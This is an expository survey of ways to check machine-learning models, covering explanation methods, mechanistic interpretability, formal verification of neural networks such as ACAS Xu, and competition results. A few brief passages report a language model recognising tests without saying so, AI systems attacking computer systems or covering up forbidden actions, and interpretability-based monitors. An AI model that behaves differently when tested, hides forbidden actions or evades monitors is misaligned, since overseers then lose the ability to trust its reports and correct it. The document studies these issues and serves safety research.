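Foundation models are also unusually hard to debug. A hospital that uses boosted trees at least has a model fitted to its own patients, which its staff can probe, whereas each prediction from a foundation model depends on a general-purpose network and on every patient record in its input. Cheng and colleagues warn that mislabelled or unrepresentative records can degrade the predictions without anyone noticing.

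### Images, language and large physical systems

On data other than tables, readable models usually fall much further behind opaque ones. A single pixel means almost nothing on its own, unlike a column in a table. An additive model with one curve per pixel would be useless for recognizing birds, for example, because a bird can appear anywhere in a photograph.

Rudin and colleagues made part of a neural network readable by adding a layer that compares patches of a new image with patches from the training images, called prototypes. The network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and the weighted similarities determine the answer. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But a deep network still calculates the similarities, so a user can see which patches it matched but not why it rated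 them as similar. If it matched them by the colour of the background, the user may not be able to tell from the picture.

No readable model of language performs nearly as well as a large neural network. A linear model can classify documents by giving each word a weight, and anyone can look up the weights, but nobody can hold 50,000 of them in mind. When words tend to occur together, the model can also divide weight among them arbitrarily, so a word with a negative weight may be common in documents the model rates highly. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once. By that standard, a linear model with thousands of terms is opaque, even though its formula is simple.

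Equation discovery is also hard to apply to large systems, because the number of candidate terms grows much faster than the number of variables. With three variables, there are 10 candidate terms up to the second power, including products of two variables. With 100 variables there are 5,151, and with 1,000 there are 501,501 for each of the 1,000 equations. A weather model has millions of variables. Brunton and colleagues recovered equations for the swirling flow behind an obstacle after reducing the flow to a few coordinates. This works when a few patterns dominate the motion, which is often not the case in turbulence.

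### Whether users catch the mistakes

Even when a model is short enough to read, the people who use it may not benefit. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same prediction.

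Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely, although they would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting them.

The researchers then included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who saw the formula had the information needed to spot this, yet they corrected the estimate less than those who did not see it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

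The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Participants who saw the formula did worse again when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference between the groups when there was one.

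The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, not doctors or engineers, and they had only a short time to get used to one linear model. An expert who uses the same model every day might do better. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a judge or a nurse will catch a model's errors just because they can see its formula. Warning users about unusual cases seems to help more, and developers could add such a warning to an opaque model too.

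The experiments cast less doubt on whether readability helps the people who build and check models. The researchers knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they had seen in its formula how much it added for a bathroom. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with an opaque model.

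## Explaining an opaque model after it is trained

Readable models perform much worse than opaque networks on images and language, so developers often keep the opaque network and rely on post hoc explanations, despite Rudin's objections. Most of these explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its influence on one prediction. But "influence" can mean several things, and methods that sound alike often measure different kinds of influence.

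### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used method that borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction. Input i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

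where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S keep their values from this case and the rest vary as they do in the data. Imagine somebody revealing the inputs one at a time. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, so φᵢ is the average change in the expected prediction at the moment i becomes known.

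Suppose the cantilever network predicts the drop only for steel bars 21 millimetres square. The drop in millimetres is close to FL³, where F is the load in kilograms and L is the length in metres. The laboratory's bars are 1 or 2 metres long and carry 1 or 2 kilograms, with all four combinations equally common. An engineer wants to explain the network's prediction of 16 millimetres for a 2-metre bar carrying 2 kilograms.

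The four combinations give drops of 1, 2, 8 and 16 millimetres, so the average is 6.75. If the engineer knows only that the bar is 2 metres long, the expected drop is (8 + 16)/2 = 12. Knowing only that the load is 2 kilograms gives (2 + 16)/2 = 9. With two inputs there are two orders, each with a weight of one half:

φ(length) = ½[(12 − 6.75) + (16 − 9)] = 6.125

φ(load) = ½[(9 − 6.75) + (16 − 12)] = 3.125

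The two contributions add up to 9.25, the amount by which this bar sags more than the average. Length alone accounts for 5.25 of it and load alone for 2.25. The other 1.75 comes from having a long bar and a heavy load together, and the formula splits it equally between them.

The result divides one prediction between two inputs. It does not show that the drop grows with the cube of the length, so the engineer can't use it to predict the drop for a 3-metre bar.

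Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division meets three conditions. The attributions plus the average prediction must equal the model's prediction, and a missing input must get an attribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its attribution must not fall. These conditions are reasonable for a fair division, but they don't guarantee that the attributions answer the user's question.

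The calculation also needs approximations. Twenty inputs have over a million subsets, so software evaluates only a sample of them. The software also commonly assumes that the inputs vary independently. If technicians had hung heavy weights only on short bars, the software would still use the network's predictions for heavy weights on long bars, although the network had no training data for them.

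### Local surrogates and saliency maps

LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of an input and records the model's prediction for each. For a photograph, it alters the copies by replacing patches with the average of their surroundings. LIME then fits a simple model, usually linear, to the predictions, giving more weight to copies close to the original. This simple model is called a local surrogate because it approximates the opaque model near one case. Its coefficients describe how the opaque model responds near that case, but do not show how far away the description still holds. They also depend on how the developer defines "near".

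Saliency maps colour the pixels of an image by their influence. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's score changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter. That may reveal little about a larger change, such as removing an object. Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

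IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

These attributions add up to f(x) − f(b). All of these methods also work on the steel bar, where anyone can check the arithmetic.

| Method | Length | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with the laboratory's bars | 6.125 mm | 3.125 mm |
| Shapley values, compared with zero length and zero load | 8 mm | 8 mm |
| Integrated gradients, compared with zero length and zero load | 12 mm | 4 mm |
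| Gradient | 24 mm per metre | 8 mm per kilogram |

All of these rows are calculated correctly. With the same baseline, Shapley values assign equal importance to length and load, while integrated gradients assign three times as much to length as to load. Measuring a real bar could not show which method is right, because the two methods define importance differently.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the failures of post hoc methods to two causes that also apply here. Gradients describe the effects of tiny changes, while people usually want to know about larger ones. Methods that remove or replace inputs test the model on cases outside its training data, such as a bar of zero length in the laboratory's case.

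### Explanations of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that people's tendency to trust a saliency map when it highlights the right part of the picture can mislead them. The researchers replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal after this.

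When researchers randomised the network's layers, the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM, which marks regions using the last convolutional layer, changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map for the randomised network as for the trained one. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. The pixels kept much of their ranking by absolute value, but their signs no longer matched the original map.

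In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about what a handwritten 0 looks like, yet maps from several methods still traced the digit. The maps looked right because they followed the input image, and a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces similar pictures.

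However, the test can be too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. If a picture contains one prominent object, even a random network may respond most to that object. The researchers therefore combined several objects in one image and let only one determine the label. Guided backpropagation then passed the test because its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed clearly from those of a random network. So failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless, but it does show that a plausible map of an ordinary photograph is weak evidence.

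In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) review reports that many kinds of method besides saliency maps give plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. These include some methods that intervene on a network's internal workings. They compare the problem to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with an uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

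### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy treated as a reason to refuse a loan in one explanation and as a reason to approve it in another.

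The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on court records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

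As the steel bar example shows, two methods can give different explanations without either being wrong. Users need to know which method answers their question, but few seem to. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements between methods, 86 percent of the answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing.

One remedy is to score explanations by how faithfully they describe the model, but researchers also disagree about how to score them. One score measures how far the output falls when a tester removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. Another measures how far it falls when the tester keeps only those inputs. For example, an alarm might sound if either of two sensors is hot. When both are hot, an explanation that names only the left sensor does perfectly on the second score, because that sensor alone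 keeps the alarm on. The same explanation fails on the first score, because the right sensor keeps the alarm on when the left is removed.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted faithfulness scores can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Another kind of score checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output. Some methods, including SHAP, are designed to add up in this way, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such methods pass the check trivially.

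### Why attributions can mislead

Even when users agree on a method, its output may not contain the answer they want. Suppose a bank's model gives a customer with a credit limit of 3,000 dollars a score of 0.7, and the score would be 0.4 with a limit of zero. If the credit limit affects the score independently of the other inputs, both SHAP and integrated gradients, with zero as the baseline, give it an attribution of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The customer can't infer from this that a higher limit would raise the score, because the attribution depends only on the scores at limits of zero and 3,000 dollars. It would still be 0.3 if the score peaked at 2,000 dollars and was falling at 3,000.

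Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this observation into a theorem. It covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and which treats inputs separately when the model does. For any behaviour near a case and any attribution value, they construct a model that has both. They fix the model's behaviour near the case, then change its behaviour further away until the attribution has the chosen value. ReLU networks are flexible enough to allow this construction.

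Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to inputs close to a customer's data and still receive the same attribution. A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell the models apart, so in the worst case the user does no better than guessing. The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which these methods give the right answer, but a user could read a linear model's weights directly.

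Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst case need not be typical. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

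Their alternative is to query the model directly, changing the input and recording the output. If the output can never change by more than the input does, their formula implies that five random queries have a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of detecting a 1 percent effect from a 5 percent change in one input. For ten inputs that vary together, a similar chance of detection takes about 20,000 queries. This takes a lot of computation, but the user knows what the queries test.

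Another impossibility result, proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) and checked by computer, is that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when some inputs carry the same information. If all the laboratory's bars have the same cross-section and material, for example, their mass is proportional to their length, so one network may rely on length and an equally accurate one on mass. A ranking that is faithful to each network will change when the developer retrains. To stay the same, it must either be wrong about one of the networks or leave length and mass tied. As with equally accurate readable models, the network's reliance on mass may be an accident of training.

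### Reading a network's internal workings

Attributions treat the network as a function from inputs to outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to find out what happens in between. They record the activations, which are the numbers the network's units produce while it processes an input, and look for patterns that correspond to something recognisable.

Single units are often hard to interpret. One unit in a well-known image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector a as a weighted sum of directions:

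a ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

Training keeps most of the weights c at zero while making the sum match a. A researcher then looks at the inputs for which a particular weight is large and names the corresponding direction, or feature.

A feature's name is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the network. Suppose an engineer thinks one feature of the original cantilever network represents the stiffness of the material. The engineer runs the network on a steel bar, replaces that feature's value with the one recorded for an aluminium bar of the same size, and changes nothing else. If the engineer is right, the predicted drop should roughly triple, because aluminium is about a third as stiff as steel. Replacing an unrelated feature should hardly change the prediction, and the same procedure should not produce the tripling in an untrained network. Without these controls, an intervention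 may just disturb the network in a way that happens to look meaningful.

Interventions can also test attributions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, then changed the features inside the model and measured the effects. The scores correlated weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and not significantly with its direction. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

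In one scientific case, researchers could check what they found inside a network against what astronomers already knew. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a network on the observed motions of the sun, planets and large moons. They built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, but not the law of gravity or the masses. One part of the network calculated the force between each pair of bodies. The researchers applied symbolic regression to that part and recovered Newton's law of gravitation, along with accurate estimates of the masses. The case is favourable, though, because they had designed one part of the network to represent a force.

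### The state of the field in December 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that fully explaining the mechanisms of large language models has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from that long-standing aim and now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes that change as a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

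Translating a model's internal activity into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain information about the vector.

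Training rewards only the reconstruction, so the description can be false when read as English. The researchers therefore check their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had identified some situations as tests, although its output did not mention this, and independent methods supported the finding.

Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Their output still needs cleaning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a related tool partly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words.

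Some researchers are more hopeful about a full account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the early evidence for tangled networks was misread. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, calls this a working hypothesis. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job. Even if they hold up, knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

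### What explanations can support

Explanations are most useful when someone can check what they suggest. If a saliency map for the pneumonia network highlights a hospital's metal marker, the developer can cover the marker and see whether the prediction changes. If it does, the map has helped find a bug, even if the method is often wrong. A map without suspicious spots doesn't rule out such a bug, because the differences between hospitals may be spread across the whole image.

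Scientists can use explanations in the same way to find hypotheses, provided they test those hypotheses on new data. Investigators can also use explanations after an incident. Lindsey describes growing demand for this at Anthropic, after cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator has a specific event to explain and can compare evidence from inside the model with logs and repeated runs, whereas a monitor meant to catch the next incident has to work on cases nobody has examined yet.

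An explanation describes only the model, so it cannot replace validation, which compares the model with the world. If an opaque model had learned the asthma rule, a perfectly faithful explanation would have shown the rule, but not that intensive care was the reason for it. Accordingly, Jakeman and colleagues list explaining a model's mechanism separately from validation, as the last of their 16 recommendations. EASA, the European aviation regulator, likewise has explainability objectives in addition to its other requirements.

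## Proving properties of a neural network

Tests and explanations both examine a network on particular inputs. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, and nobody has to understand how the network works to obtain one. The engineer chooses a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and a program tries to show that

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

where f is the trained network. For the cantilever network, X might be all steel bars between 1 and 2 metres long with loads of up to 2 kilograms, and Y all drops between 0 and 20 millimetres. There are infinitely many such bars, so even a million good test results would leave gaps between the bars tested.

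The program searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the two standard criteria for such programs. A program is sound if a property holds whenever the program reports a proof, and complete if it finds a proof whenever the property holds.

Researchers call this neural network verification. Like the verification of a simulation, it uses no measurements, so the proof will not reveal whether the engineer is wrong about how far real bars sag.

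### Bounds and case splits

Most proof tools rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Linear programming, a standard method, can then quickly find the largest output. The difficulty is that a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units, although many can never occur.

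Interval bounds avoid listing the cases. The program feeds a range through the network instead of a single number and calculates the range of each unit in turn. Take a network with two units,

y = relu(x) + relu(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1

Both units are on throughout this range, so y = x + (1 − x) = 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y ≤ 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so interval bounds put y between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because they are calculated as if both units could equal 1 at once, when in fact one is large only when the other is small.

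The program can tighten the bounds by splitting the range at x = 0.5 and treating each half separately.

| Range of x | relu(x) | relu(1 − x) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

On both halves, y is at most 1.5, which completes the proof. With k equal pieces, the bounds are 1 − 1/k and 1 + 1/k, so proving y ≤ 1.1 takes ten pieces. Checking ten pieces takes little computation, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into ten pieces makes 100,000 boxes, and doing the same for a small image of 784 pixels makes 10⁷⁸⁴.

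Better tools therefore keep track of formulas as well as ranges. In the example, a program that records the two units as x and 1 − x can add them and get exactly 1 without splitting. If a unit might be on or off, the program encloses it between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above (z + 1)/2 and never below az, where a can be any number from 0 to 1. For y = relu(x) − x/2 with x in the same range, interval bounds give −0.5 to 1.5. The upper line gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5, and the lower line with a = 1/2 gives y ≥ 0. Together they give 0 to 0.5, the true range of y.

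In larger networks the lines usually leave some slack, even with well-chosen slopes. The program then picks a unit, considers the cases "on" and "off" separately, and calculates new bounds for each. It continues until it has proved the property in every case or found a counterexample.

### Why some cases are hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. It is NP-hard because logic puzzles can be rewritten as networks. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then "a or b" equals 1 − relu(1 − a − b), which is 0 only when both are 0. With one such unit for each condition in the puzzle, and a few more to rule out values between 0 and 1, the network has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

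A polynomial-time method for every network, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, would therefore give polynomial-time methods for all these puzzles and every other problem in the class NP. Nobody has found such a method. But NP-completeness does not prove that the hard cases need exponential time, and we can infer little from it about how long a typical case takes.

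### ACAS Xu

The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a system that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. Every second, it reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers computed the best advice in advance for a huge number of situations and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. They worried that the table was too large for the memory of certified aircraft computers, so they explored training neural networks to reproduce it.

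The prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Together they needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs were the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It gave each advisory a score, and the prototype chose the advisory with the lowest score.

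Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues objected that this could not rule out bad advice for inputs between the tested ones. Their program, Reluplex, extends the standard algorithm for linear programming. It lets some units break the ReLU rule while it searches, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. On eight simple trial properties, the best of five existing solvers solved three within four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

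They then checked ten properties that mattered for the system.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
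| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Time limit reached |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, refuted 36 and left 5 unresolved. Together, the finished runs took about ten days of computing time.

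Of the two refuted properties, property 8 failed in a situation where the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They decided that the behaviour that violated property 2 was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so a network that has just advised a turn may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the other aircraft is far away. In this case the mistake was in the specification, and the engineers found it only because they had written the specification precisely enough for a program to check.

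### The 2026 competition

Proof tools have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, including the five that Reluplex had left unsolved. The time limit was 116 seconds per task, and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, often needed about two. Some of the improvement comes from running the calculations on graphics processors.

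The main part of the competition had 3,373 tasks in 24 groups, and 13 tools competed. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 tasks, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108. Its developers had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
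| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice or scores stay within limits | 186 of 186 |
| Predictor of remaining life for aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Prediction stays in range or moves in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
| Predictor of power grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | Settings come close to meeting the grid's physical limits | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
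| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved every task for VGG16 but just over 60% of the tasks for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Difficulty depends heavily on how many units can switch on or off within X, and some of the VGG16 tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. All the networks in the competition were far smaller than large language models, which have billions of parameters.

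Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but the network then tends to make more mistakes. One group of tasks used networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network labelled 84 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66 percent that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For a network of the same design and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. Ordinary networks label well over 90 percent of these images correctly.

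### False proofs

A proof tool is a complicated program and may contain bugs. The organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, but eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one wrong answer in 2026. Agate gave 955 wrong answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one.

These counts include both proofs of false properties, which some tools reported, and missing or invalid counterexamples from others. Agate's developer, for instance, found that a last-minute bug had spoiled its counterexamples. False proofs are more serious because they could lead engineers to put an unsafe network into service, while an invalid counterexample wastes their time.

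The counts probably also miss some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples many inputs and reports a property as proved if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the organisers counted 204 of them as solved. For the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may all be correct, but any false ones could easily have gone undetected because the task designers had removed images with easily found counterexamples.

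Two groups of tasks are meant to catch such errors. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, rewritten as networks. The other has counterexamples designed to be hard to find, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer in that group. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Rounding

Most tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 0 in double precision because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it equals 1. A graphics processor may add up a network's signals in a different order from the one assumed in the proof.

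Rounding errors are usually tiny, but a proof that y ≤ 1.5 fails if the deployed network returns 1.5000001. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that an attacker can use these errors to construct images that defeat a tool's guarantee. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the errors are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs existing tools produce.

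Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the main tasks twice. They counted 62 wrong answers when they required an exact violation, and 495 when they also accepted counterexamples that missed an exact violation by up to a millionth, because more counterexamples then contradicted the tools' proofs.

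Engineers can account for rounding with extra work. If they can show that rounding never changes the output by more than 0.01, they can prove y ≤ 1.49 and rely on y ≤ 1.5. PyRAT, one of the competition's tools, accounts for rounding when run on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also prove properties of the deployed program itself, but the usual file format for exchanging networks omits details that such a proof needs.

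### No definition of a pedestrian

Better tools cannot help if nobody can write down X and Y. Engineers could do this for ACAS Xu because every input is a physical quantity, so they could express "directly ahead" as a range of angles and "near" as a range of distances. A car's camera supplies only pixel values. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, somebody would have to specify exactly which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to do this, which is why developers train networks on examples.

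Researchers usually prove a substitute called local robustness. They take an image x and a small number ε, and ask for a proof that the network gives the same label to every image x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

This property is precise enough for a program to check, but proving it falls far short of showing that the network is safe. A network that labels every image "no pedestrian" is robust for any ε. If a network misses a pedestrian in the original image, a proof of robustness shows only that it will also miss that pedestrian in all the slightly altered versions.

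The proof also covers very few of the images a car's camera will record. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale. If a pedestrian moves half a metre or it starts to rain, many pixels change by far more than that. So even if engineers have proved robustness around thousands of test images, the next image from the camera will almost certainly lie outside the sets those proofs cover.

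Some researchers choose more meaningful sets of inputs. One group of competition tasks describes how an indoor scene changes when the camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another group, a second network generates pictures of a car ahead from the car's distance and four numbers that represent other conditions. The verification tool must prove that the distance the network under test estimates from each picture is close to the distance used to generate it. The proof covers every picture the generator can produce from inputs in the stated range, but engineers still have to show that real camera images resemble these pictures.

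The same difficulty arises with language. In one group of tasks, a list of 30 numbers represents each sentence, and X is the smallest box that contains several variants of a sentence. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes. But a point in such a box may not correspond to any real sentence, so some of these counterexamples may be harmless.

Proofs are more useful where engineers know what must be true. They might prove that the cantilever network always predicts a larger drop for a longer bar, even for 3-metre bars, which the laboratory never measured. No set of tests could establish this. But they could not prove that the prediction for a 3-metre bar is accurate without knowing roughly how far such a bar sags. A proof can therefore make up for missing measurements only to the extent that people already know what a correct answer would look like.

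### Aircraft and network together

A system may be unsafe even when each of its network's outputs satisfies a correct property. Properties 3 and 4 of ACAS Xu require a turn when the other aircraft is directly ahead. A network could satisfy them by advising weak left and weak right turns, alternating every second, while the aircraft flew almost straight on. To prove that the system avoids collisions, engineers have to analyse the network together with the motion of both aircraft over time, which is called closed-loop analysis.

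In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did this under favourable assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. Bak and Tran started from every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, then ran the networks to check whether the networks would have given the advice that led to the near-collision. If they could trace a path back to where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart and the system was not yet active, the system could fail to prevent that near-collision.

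To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. This changes the system slightly, so a collision in the rounded version might not occur in the original. They made the rounding finer until they found collisions in the original system too. The prototype could therefore fail under ideal conditions, even though Katz and colleagues had proved most of the properties they checked.

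Bak and Tran could guarantee safety for the rounded version when they set tighter limits on the speed of the aircraft the system controls. Other researchers have proved that open-source networks of the same family avoid collisions in closed loop, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). These proofs are possible because the networks are small and have few inputs. The proofs also depend on assumptions about how the aircraft move, which engineers have to validate separately. Safety Nets combine a compact network with a lookup table whose correctness engineers can prove.

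## Independent checks on outputs and simpler backup controllers

Researchers have formally proved that some small collision-avoidance networks are safe under stated assumptions, but nobody can yet prove much of practical value about large networks that read camera images or design molecules. Engineers can sometimes use such a network without trusting it, if they add a separate check or backup controller that they do trust. When the network produces a finished product, such as a design, they can check it before anyone uses it. When the network steers a vehicle, there is no time to verify that each command is the right one, so engineers add a monitor that switches to a simpler controller early enough for that controller to keep the vehicle safe.

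### Answers that are easier to check than to find

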